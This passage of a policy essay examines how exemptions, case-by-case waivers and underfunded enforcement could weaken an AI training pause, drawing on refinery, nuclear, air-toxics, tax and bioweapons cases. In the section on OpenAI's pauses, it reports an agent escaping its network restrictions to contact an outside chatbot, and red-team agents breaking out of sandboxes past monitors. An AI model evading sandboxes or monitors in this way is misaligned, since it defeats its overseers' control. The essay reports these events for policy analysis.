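A defence exemption could let through the most. It has no natural upper limit, and the government enforcing the pause would also be the one using the exemption, as Japan was when it issued permits for its own whaling. Military programmes are usually secret, so outsiders couldn't estimate w. A general model trained for an army has the same capabilities as one trained for sale, and the company that trained it under contract would keep the experience and perhaps the weights. In an agreement between rivals, each side would have to assume that the other's exempt programme was large.

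Safety research has a better claim, because one purpose of a pause is to give that research time. How much the exemption releases depends on what the researchers need to do. To test an existing model they have to run it and perhaps fine-tune it, which takes little computation compared with training it. To learn whether a new method produces a safer model at full size, they might need exactly the training run that the pause forbids, and the result would be a powerful model whatever their motive. (Who decides what counts as safety work is the problem of definition from the previous section.)

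An exemption for narrow models, such as those that forecast the weather, might barely weaken a pause, and Barnett's proposed limits on research would not cover narrower uses of AI. But a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field, which is why Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. A model that only writes and tests software would also be narrow, and it might be the most useful kind for people trying to build better AI under the cap.

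A training limit exempts the running of existing models by not mentioning it. That protects the products people already use, but it also lets companies keep using their best models for AI research. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of that to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only one company, but it suggests that this exemption could be among the largest.

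### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

Companies have paused parts of their own work, and the scope of those pauses gives some idea of what developers would want a legal pause to exempt. These pauses are weaker evidence about a law, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and its forthcoming model Astra showed early signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer and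 continued smaller-scale training and evaluations in the meantime.

The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let individual workloads resume after checks, and moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. That priority is a mild form of safety exemption, because safety work went first but still had to follow the stricter rules. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

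The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The pause included evaluation, which one would expect to be exempt for safety reasons. It did not cover less capable models.

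To end the pause, OpenAI had to test its repairs, so it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Even so, in these tests agents did what had caused the pause, though this time under observation. A legal pause with no exemption for such tests could be very hard to end safely.

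OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost". The company explained the resumption publicly on 23 October. The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

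### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so companies should go slowly enough to take care. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

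Anthropic therefore stopped much less than OpenAI had in September, though for longer. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Other research continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

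For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account of the essay, reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

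In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software engineer objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety work. The engineer notes that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not hold up what it was selling that quarter. He accepts that something was delayed, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. On the questions in the table above, Anthropic's exemption for safety work resembles the one for scientific whaling, since the user decides when it applies and doesn't have to prove its need to anyone. Anthropic publishes less than Japan did, since Japan reported the number of whales it caught.

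Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much these measures would delay AI development. Delaying pre-training for six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic's 14-day bar applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

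By his figures, six weeks without pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by little more than 5% of that time, while the 14-day bar on internal use delays automated research by about 14 days. The pre-training delay probably has so little effect because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the January run with a better plan. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the project's assumption that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but that gives it no obvious reason to rate the 14-day bar so far above the six-week delay, since Anthropic proposed both.

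### A waiting period in law

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on all frontier companies, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. He also proposes risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and a power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation, but Diario TI points out that his essay gives no values for the thresholds. Smaller companies would be exempt, and safety work would be allowed during the wait.

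Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and automated white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls his assumptions generous because he has the rule start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements. If the law compared each model with its immediate predecessor, a company could release a series of small upgrades and never have to wait.

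*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal that the forum user annawang (2026) published a few weeks before the essay, would close that gap. It would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until the developer had to wait again. The wait would start when the developer sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that the company cannot swap in a different version afterwards. It would last ten days at first and might rise to 90.

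Her exemption for safety is also narrower than Anthropic's. During the wait, the developer may use the model only for safety testing, whereas Anthropic's exemption allows any alignment or security research that the company does with the model's help. But she also exempts further training of the same weights, arguing that developers would otherwise submit fewer versions for testing, and that a halt in training would let better methods pile up and be used all at once when it ended. The model could therefore keep improving during the wait, and the version the auditor first registered could be out of date by the time the company may use it.

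In an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage, the auditor could release one named version early for that incident alone. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed number of days. Under Article 53, by contrast, a government's authorisation stands unless the Commission intervenes.

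## Waivers: permission granted case by case

A waiver goes to one named party, which has to apply and wait for an official to decide, whereas anyone whose conduct fits an exemption can usually rely on it without asking.

Suppose a council bans heavy lorries from the town centre, and a furniture maker asks to bring in one twelve-tonne lorry every Tuesday because its only gate opens onto the high street. One lorry a week barely affects traffic, and the firm would suffer without it, so the council agrees. A month later a rival applies and attaches a copy of the first permission. The rival's gate is merely awkward, but if the council refuses, it will have to explain why it favours one firm over a competitor. If it agrees again, the third applicant can cite two decisions.

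Nobody at these meetings has much reason to argue against a permission, because each one benefits its applicant a lot and hardly harms any one resident. Residents would care about thirty permissions together, but the council votes on each separately. Waivers can therefore raise w, the share of covered activity that officials release, without any single decision that opponents could identify as the mistake.

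During the oil shortages of the 1970s, the American government controlled oil prices and told companies how to share supplies. An office in what became the Department of Energy could excuse a single company from these controls. In *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984), the Yale law professor Peter Schuck studied four groups of the office's decisions. According to the Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE*, a summary of the study, he began from the point that rules have to be broad, so they unfairly burden some parties whose circumstances the agency could not foresee. By relieving those parties one at a time, the office made a good deal of energy policy.

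For example, refiners with cheap, price-controlled oil owed payments to refiners without it. In 1975 the office excused Delta Refining from enough of these payments to keep the company near its past profitability. Other refiners asked for the same treatment, and the formula from Delta's case became the standard test. Using the same formula was fair to the other refiners, but it turned relief for one company into a second rule that Congress had never voted on.

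### Small refineries and the biofuel mandate

The best counts of waivers come from the Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007. It requires American refiners and fuel importers to put a minimum volume of biofuel, mostly corn ethanol, into the country's petrol and diesel. They prove compliance with credits called RINs (renewable identification numbers), each representing roughly a gallon of biofuel. They can earn RINs by blending biofuel or buy them from others.

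A small refinery may petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption on the ground of "disproportionate economic hardship". The agency grants each exemption to one refinery for one year, so it is a waiver in the sense used here. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, even if it belongs to a very large company. At the start of 2019 there were 53 such refineries, with about 12% of the country's refining capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*.

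| Compliance year | Petitions granted | Credits excused (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | fewer than 10 | 190 |
| 2014 | fewer than 10 | 210 |
| 2015 | fewer than 10 | 290 |
| 2016 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1,430 |
| 2019 | 29 | 1,460 |
| 2020 | 24 | 770 |
| 2021 | 25 | 1,060 |
| 2022 | 22 | 830 |
| 2023 | 26 | 930 |
| 2024 | 28 | 1,130 |
| 2025 | 29 | 1,760 |

The credit figures up to 2018 come from *Upholding the RFS* (2020) by Growth Energy, an ethanol trade group, which cites the EPA's docket. The rows from 2019 onwards are totals of decisions that the EPA made only in 2025 and 2026, after years of litigation. The amount of petrol and diesel exempted from the mandate rose from 1.98 billion gallons for 2013 to 17.05 billion for 2017 (EPA, 2021). The 2018 mandate was 19.29 billion gallons of renewable fuel, according to EIA, the government's energy statistics agency,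 so the waivers for that year removed about 7% of it.

Officials loosened the hardship test while the statute's wording stayed the same, a form of weakening called conversion. Congress had never defined the hardship, so in 2011 the Department of Energy devised a scoring matrix with two parts. One measured whether the programme hit a refinery unusually hard, and the other whether it threatened the refinery's viability. At first a refinery generally had to pass both thresholds. In December 2015 congressional negotiators directed the department to recommend 50% relief for a refinery that passed either one. The EPA then went further and exempted such refineries completely, a practice it set out in a 2019 memorandum. It granted 35 of 37 petitions for 2017 (Voegele, 2019, *US EPA approves another 2017 small refinery exemption to RFS*).

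The EPA kept petitioners' names and its decisions on them confidential, so a refinery could not easily point to a competitor's success. The growth in waivers therefore had less to do with applicants citing each other than the council example would suggest. The courts put a different kind of pressure on the agency. A refinery that was denied a waiver could sue, and judges overturned several denials for errors in the individual analysis. When a biofuel trade association sued over the rising number of grants, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the association was challenging a general pattern instead of a particular final decision. Opponents of waivers had to challenge individual grants, whose details were secret.

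In January 2020 a federal appeals court in Denver threw out three refinery exemptions, partly because it read the law as allowing a refinery an "extension" only if it had been exempt in every earlier year. According to Growth Energy, refineries responded by filing 67 petitions for the years they had missed. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

A new administration then reversed the policy. In 2022 the EPA denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries, and in 2023 it denied another 26 petitions. It reasoned that refiners recover the cost of credits through higher fuel prices, so complying causes none of them hardship. In 2024 the Washington court struck down the 2022 denials. It ruled that hardship may have causes other than the programme, and that the agency had not shown that each refinery recovered its costs in full.

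The EPA went back to granting waivers. EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025) settled 175 petitions, 93 of which the agency had denied in 2022 or 2023, and granted 140 in whole or in part. EPA (2025) and EPA (2026) report two smaller rounds, and a fourth round on 31 August 2026 covered petitions for 2025. Over the four rounds, the agency granted 186 of 231 petitions and excused 8 billion credits. In 102 of the 186 cases it excused only half the obligation, which is stricter than in 2017.

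The agency's approval rate under the same clause was therefore 95% for 2017, zero in 2022 and 80% in August 2025. Some of the refineries' circumstances will have changed, but hardly enough to explain these swings. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) still maintains that refiners in competitive markets generally recover their costs, but concedes that the Department of Energy's viability test assumes they recover nothing and so probably overstates the burden. EPA uses the test anyway because it lacks the local price data to show how much each refinery recovers. In effect, a refinery with a good enough score gets relief unless EPA can prove that the refinery does not need it. The congressional audit office's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (GAO, 2022) found that EPA and the Department of Energy lacked the information and procedures to ensure that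 their decisions were valid.

### What changes when the rule is a mandate

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires an activity, while a pause would forbid one. When the EPA excuses a refinery from blending, it can raise other refiners' shares so that the country still uses the intended volume. It did not do this for 2018, so the 31 waivers lowered the total requirement. Since then it has tried to correct for waivers in advance. For 2025 it estimated that it would excuse about 990 million credits and moved 70% of that into other refiners' obligations for 2026 and 2027, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). It actually excused 1,760 million. In October 2026 the agency proposed to shift all of it to larger refiners, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026).

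Shifting the burden also gives the companies that must take it on a strong motive to oppose waivers. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade group, called the August 2026 grants a step backward (*EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*, BIC Magazine, 2026). It objected partly to the size of the grants and partly to who would have to make up for them.

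Under a ban, other companies cannot make up for a waiver in this way. If one company gets permission to train a very large model, the others are already training none and cannot train fewer. The biofuel law also limits how much can be waived, because only small refineries can apply and they hold about an eighth of capacity. A ban with a general waiver clause has no such limit unless its drafters write one.

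### The nuclear suppliers' waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of countries that export nuclear technology under common conditions of sale. They formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From 1992 the Group's guidelines restricted sales of reactors and fuel to countries that let international inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. This condition did not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India had weapons and had not signed the treaty, so it could not qualify.

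On 6 September 2008 the Group's 45 members lifted this condition for India's civil programme. They based the waiver on steps that India had promised or already taken (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). India was to separate its civil from its military facilities, open the civil ones to inspection, bring its export controls into line with the Group's, keep its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty against producing material for weapons. The waiver had no end date, and members only had to tell each other what they had sold. The decision did not directly address what would happen if India tested another weapon (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008).

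Supporters could point out that India's plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, more than before. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that the waiver broke the treaty's bargain and that the United States had put heavy pressure on six governments that objected.

Countries soon used the waiver as an argument in other disputes. When the Group tightened its rules on technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel in 2011, India's foreign minister told parliament that the 2008 decision still governed India's nuclear trade, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011). Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, wanted the same treatment. China agreed to build more reactors there, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the Group in 2004 covered them. India applied for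 membership in 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. China held up India's application by calling for one standard for all countries outside the treaty.

Pakistan claimed equal treatment, as the accumulation argument would predict, but it does not appear to have received a waiver of its own. The Group decides by consensus, so a single member can block a second waiver, whereas getting the first took a sustained campaign by the United States. This is encouraging for an AI agreement with few members and a similar rule, but it is much weaker evidence about a national regulator that can issue permissions alone.

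### Presidential exemptions from air-toxics limits

A restriction can go decades without waivers and then release many plants within months. Under the American Clean Air Act, the president may exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years, with the possibility of renewal. He must determine that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* reports that no president used this power in its first 55 years, and that President Trump used it seven times in 2025. (The Natural Resources Defense Council, which also sued over methyl bromide, opposes these exemptions.)

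In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to explain by email why their plants qualified for exemption. On 8 April the president exempted coal-fired power plants from a 2024 tightening of the mercury limits until July 2029, two years past the compliance date. The exemption covered 68 plants, according to a complaint by the environmental law group Earthjustice. On 17 July he signed four more proclamations, which *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (Sowecke and Self, 2025) describes for business readers. One added three power plants on the same terms as April's, according to the American Public Power Association. Another exempted about 50 chemical plants from a rule that covers a little over 200, so that one proclamation set w for the rule at nearly a quarter. He exempted coke plants in November. In total, more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico have been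 exempted, according to a campaigning tracker, The Standing's *Trump exempts 180+ facilities from Clean Air Act air-toxics rules*.

The exempted power plants still had to meet the older mercury limits, so the waivers kept the standard at its earlier level. The dispute is over the word "available". The president found in the coke proclamation that the technology did not exist "in a commercially viable form" in time for the deadline. Earthjustice argues that the equipment exists and that the exemptions are really meant to spare companies the cost while the administration works to repeal the rules. The EPA's invitation gives some support to the claim about purpose, since it offered the exemptions "while EPA reconsiders these rules". If the repeal succeeds before an exemption runs out, the plant will never have had to comply with the rules.

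Environmental groups sued over the coal, chemical and coke exemptions in the federal trial court in Washington, but none of the suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether the exemptions are legal. The suits are hard to win because the statute makes both conditions depend on the president's own determination, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess a president on national security. By contrast, the biofuel programme at least required an agency to score each petition and give reasons that a court could review.

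### The case for a power to waive

Officials write general rules because they cannot hold a hearing for every company, but any general rule will hit a few people harder than intended. *The FERC Adjustments Process* (1980), an article on natural gas regulation, calls this generality both the main attraction of rulemaking and a major source of criticism. Congress addressed the problem in a 1978 gas law by requiring a procedure for case-by-case relief. Without such a procedure, a rule might not last, because the first sympathetic victim would become an argument for repealing it.

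"In Defense of Big Waiver" (David Barron and Todd Rakoff, *Columbia Law Review*, 2013) makes a broader case for statutes in which Congress sets detailed requirements and also lets an agency set the central ones aside. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, for instance, required every American school pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. No state was going to meet that target, and Congress was years late in revising the law, so the Education Department excused most states in return for other reforms. Barron and Rakoff argue that such a power can keep an ageing law workable, and that it restrains an agency more than a blank delegation does, because Congress's own rule applies until the agency justifies a departure from it. "Old Statutes, New Problems" (Freeman and Spence, 2014) adds some support from energy and environmental law, finding that agencies adapted outdated statutes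 carefully while Congress was largely absent.

Waivers are a serious answer to drift, but for a compute limit they work in only one direction. An authority could license harmless training runs that an old threshold had started to catch. It could not use a waiver to stop a dangerous run that better methods had brought below the threshold, because a waiver can only permit things. Schools could accept new obligations in exchange for relief from an impossible one, but a developer under the limit needs no waiver, so the authority could not bargain with one.

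The defence also assumes that the applicant's situation is unusual. If nearly every covered company can show the same hardship, the authority is rewriting the rule case by case, which the legislature could do openly. A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, since companies with weak cases may not bother to apply. A rate that swings from 95% to zero and back up to 80% with changes of administration is more suspicious. After the oil controls, ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that Congress consider writing the criteria for exceptions into the law. It also wanted agencies with emergency programmes to check periodically whether the emergency continued.

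### Licensing single training runs

A government that paused training above a compute threshold might let an authority license single runs. Nobody has operated such a system, so what follows is inference. (American officials do license individual exports of AI chips, which a later section covers.)

A defence ministry could claim it needed a particular model, and the evidence would be classified. The authority would have trouble refusing a request it could not fully examine, especially if it answered to the same government.

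A company might apply for a waiver to train a drug-design model above the compute limit. Patients with a specific disease would speak in support of the application, while most of the people the pause protects would not know about it. The authority could ask whether a smaller or more specialised model would do, much as the methyl bromide committee asked about other fumigants, but the applicant would know far more about this than the authority.

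The most troublesome ground is that a rival is ahead. Amodei already gives the risk of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason not to pause at all, and a company under a pause could make the same argument for one run. Outsiders can rarely check the claim, and granting it creates new claims. If the authority lets one company catch up with a foreign competitor, every other domestic company is further behind than it was. (Treaties often deal with a rival's breach through an escape clause instead, a subject for a later section.)

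An example with invented numbers shows how many licences a year would bring training back to its former pace. Suppose that before the pause developers carried out 20 runs a year above the threshold. The second-largest run used half as much computation as the largest, the third-largest used a third as much, and so on down to the twentieth. Only the three largest produced models clearly better than any before. Assume also that companies apply for their largest runs first, that licensed runs are as big as they would have been without the pause, and that research between runs continues as usual. Three licences a year would then be enough for developers to produce clearly better models as often as they did before the pause.

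| Licences a year | Share of former runs | Share of former training computation | Share of former advances at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 15% | 51% | 100% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three licences a year, the authority could truthfully report that it still blocked 85% of the runs, but the best models would be improving as fast as before the pause. If the government adopted the pause to stop those models, its effective stringency would be zero. This assumes that advances come from a few of the largest runs. If they came equally from all 20, three licences would restore only 15% of the former pace.

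How soon the authority reaches three licences a year depends on precedent. Suppose that each year one applicant gets a licence on a new argument, and that each licence leads on average to r more the following year, because competitors cite it. At r = 0.5 the number of licences levels off at two a year and never reaches three. At r = 0.8 it passes three in the fifth year and levels off at five. At r = 1 it reaches three in the third year and keeps rising by one a year. At r = 1.5 it passes three in the third year and 20, all of the former activity, in the sixth.

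We cannot infer r for AI from the other cases. Refinery waivers roughly doubled each year in 2016 and 2017, but officials were loosening the test at the same time. The nuclear suppliers seem to have issued only one waiver, so their r would be close to zero. An authority that published its reasons would make its licences easier to cite, but would also let outsiders challenge them.

A licence can also benefit companies that never applied. If the licensed company sells access to its new model, competitors can distil it. Under counting rules like the European Commission's, one licence could then let every developer build more capable models below the cap.

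## Enforcement without money, staff or powers

A restriction can stop working if nobody checks whether people obey it, even when its wording, definitions and exemptions stay the same. The town's ban still covers every lorry over ten tonnes, but nobody staffs the weighbridge, so none of them are caught. In the formula from the first section, weak enforcement lowers p, the compliance rate.

The budget often stays flat while the work grows. If a council pays for one weigher when 1,000 heavy lorries use a road each year, and still pays for one when 3,000 do, it has cut nothing, but each lorry is a third as likely to be weighed. A council can also deliberately cut the weigher's hours. That takes a dated decision by an identifiable author, but the decision is about staffing and need not mention lorries.

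Vacant posts can also weaken enforcement, even when an agency keeps its budget. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces limits on campaign donations, cannot open an investigation unless four of its six members agree. From September 2019 to December 2020 it had fewer than four members, except for about a month, so complaints piled up even though the limits were still law.

Some rules have a secretariat that never had the power to inspect. These rules were weak from the start, so strictly their weakness is not erosion. They erode if the forbidden activity later gets cheaper or easier to hide and the secretariat gets no new powers.

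### Structural deregulation

The law does little to stop a president from deliberately weakening an agency. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) contrasts this with substantive deregulation, in which an administration repeals or loosens a particular rule. The administration must then usually follow public procedures and defend the change in court, and its successor can reverse it fairly easily. In structural deregulation, a president can weaken the agency's ability to do its job by leaving posts empty, appointing no permanent head, sidelining experts, moving money elsewhere, loading staff with busywork or damaging the agency's reputation. Each step may look minor, and the combined effect shows only later.

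The law professors Freeman and Jacobs review the available legal remedies and find all of them weak. The Constitution obliges the president to execute the laws faithfully, but it isn't clear that a court could enforce that duty. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging agencies, generally does not apply to the president, and its rulemaking requirements do not cover agency management or personnel. Presidents have found ways around the statutes on the civil service, vacancies and the withholding of money that Congress has approved. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have also presumed that they should not review an agency's decision not to enforce.

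Events since then fit this account. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration go ahead with dismissing nearly 1,400 people at the Education Department while a lawsuit continued. The states that sued had argued that the department could no longer carry out duties Congress had given it, and a trial judge had agreed. The Court's majority gave no reasons.

Freeman and Jacobs conclude that only Congress can stop a determined president, and they concede that every tool it has carries serious drawbacks. Their account is about presidents, so it leaves out ordinary shifts in enforcement priorities and legislatures that deny agencies resources. A president who could not get a statutory pause repealed could still leave its inspectorate without a director. Anyone who sued would have trouble naming a decision for the court to overturn, a problem biofuel producers faced when they challenged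 a pattern of waivers.

### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. Someone who cares only about money gains by breaking a rule if

B > q × F

where B is the benefit of the violation, q is the probability that officials detect and punish it, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a haulier saves £40 by driving an overweight lorry through the town centre. The fine is £500 and the weigher checks one lorry in ten. The expected penalty is 0.10 × £500 = £50, so the haulier takes the long way round. If the council then halves the weighing budget and the weigher checks one lorry in twenty, the expected penalty falls to £25 and the haulier gains £15 on an average illegal trip.

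The effect of a cut depends on how many hauliers are close to the point where overloading becomes worthwhile. If their savings from overloading ranged evenly from nothing to £100 a trip, halving the budget would cut compliance from 50% to 25%. If every haulier saved only £10, the same cut would change nothing, and the council could conclude that it had been wasting money on weighing.

Raising the fine above £800 would also make the first haulier obey again, at almost no cost to the council. Fines can rise only so far, because judges hesitate to impose enormous ones for small offences and no company can pay more than it owns. A fine is also a poor remedy for harm that nobody can undo.

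### Audits of the richest American taxpayers

Tax law has one of the longest public records of how often officials check compliance, though it is not a technology restriction. The table gives the share of returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audited in three income groups. The figures up to 2019 come from GAO's *Trends of IRS Audit Rates and Results for Individual Taxpayers by Income* (2022), and those for 2021 come from the IRS's *Compliance presence*.

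| Tax year | $1–5 million | $5–10 million | $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| 2013 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| 2017 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 2018 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| 2019 (incomplete) | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 2021 | 0.9% | 3.9% | 6.6% |

The 2019 figures are too low because GAO counted in January 2022, when the agency could still open audits for that year. The 2021 figures are the latest for a year the agency can normally no longer reopen.

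The audit rate fell partly because the number of returns in the top group rose by 84% between 2010 and 2019. If the agency had kept auditing 2,800 of these returns for each year, the rate would still have dropped from 21% to about 11%. The rest of the fall happened because the agency did fewer audits.

Congress's funding for enforcement fell by about 29% in real terms from 2010 to 2018, while the top group's audit rate fell by 71% between the 2010 and 2017 returns. Audits of rich people are complicated and need experienced revenue agents, whose number fell by more than 40% in the decade after 2011. When agents left, their colleagues took over half-finished cases, and the average hours spent auditing someone with an income above $200,000 more than doubled. Audits of low-paid workers who claim a tax credit continued because they are mostly automated. For 2019, the agency audited 0.8% of those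 claimants, nearly the same rate as for people with incomes between $1 million and $5 million.

An inspectorate that loses money will probably keep the cheap checks and drop the hard ones. Under an AI pause, it could process small developers' forms on time but fail to look closely at the largest companies. A direct order can counteract this. The audit rate for the highest earners rose for tax year 2018 after the Treasury instructed the IRS to audit 8% of them.

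IRS funding recovered for a while. A 2022 law gave the agency nearly $80 billion over ten years, and its audit and collection staff grew from 20,098 to 27,217 in the year to September 2024. By 10 January 2026, after the Trump administration's job cuts, the number had fallen to 17,517, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, which summarizes a report by the Treasury's tax inspector general. In fiscal 2025 the agency started 30% fewer audits of individuals, and revenue from audits fell by 35%. It expects to start 2,264 audits of high-income people in fiscal 2026, down from 6,786 the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026).

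The agency's chief, Frank Bisignano, told senators in April 2026 that enforcement revenue was up 12%, with about $2 billion from its five biggest cases. Enforcement could still have weakened, because most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances and audits often take years to bring in money, as Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* points out.

None of these figures measures compliance. In 2019 the IRS published an estimate that individuals underreported their tax by $245 billion a year, but the estimate covered 2011 to 2013. A legislature that waits for such evidence will learn about a fall in p most of a decade late.

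Total tax receipts nevertheless reached a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. Higher incomes probably account for much of that, but another reason is that most tax depends little on audits. Employers and banks report what they pay people, and the agency's computers compare those reports with tax returns. One matching programme closed 987,460 cases in 2025, about twice the number of audits. Even when there are few auditors, an employee can hardly hide a salary that the employer has already reported. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be chipmakers and cloud companies reporting who holds the chips.

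### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but no organisation verifies that its members comply. In 2006 the members set up an Implementation Support Unit of three people to organise meetings and collect members' yearly declarations, and in 2022 they agreed to add a fourth post. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the convention's annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than an average McDonald's restaurant's. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million.

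The lack of inspectors helped the Soviet Union hide its violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. After joining, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave other members no way to send inspectors. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

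A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto action. Russia filed a complaint in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol that negotiators had worked on for six years, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

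CBW Events (2026), a site that reports from the convention's meetings, points out that biological weapons still did not spread as widely as many people had feared. So an unpoliced ban may do some good, most likely among states that don't much want what it bans. An unpoliced compute limit may do less, because AI companies want larger models much more than most armies have wanted biological weapons.

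Members reopened the question of verification in a working group whose mandate includes "measures on compliance and verification" (UNIDIR, 2026). In 2026, more than half a century after the treaty opened for signature, the group agreed on a paragraph to expand the support unit but left the staff numbers blank until the rest of the document is ready, according to CBW Events. The group's ninth session ended on 21 August with a short procedural report, and a week later the draft was in its seventh revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December.

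### The bodies that oversee AI now

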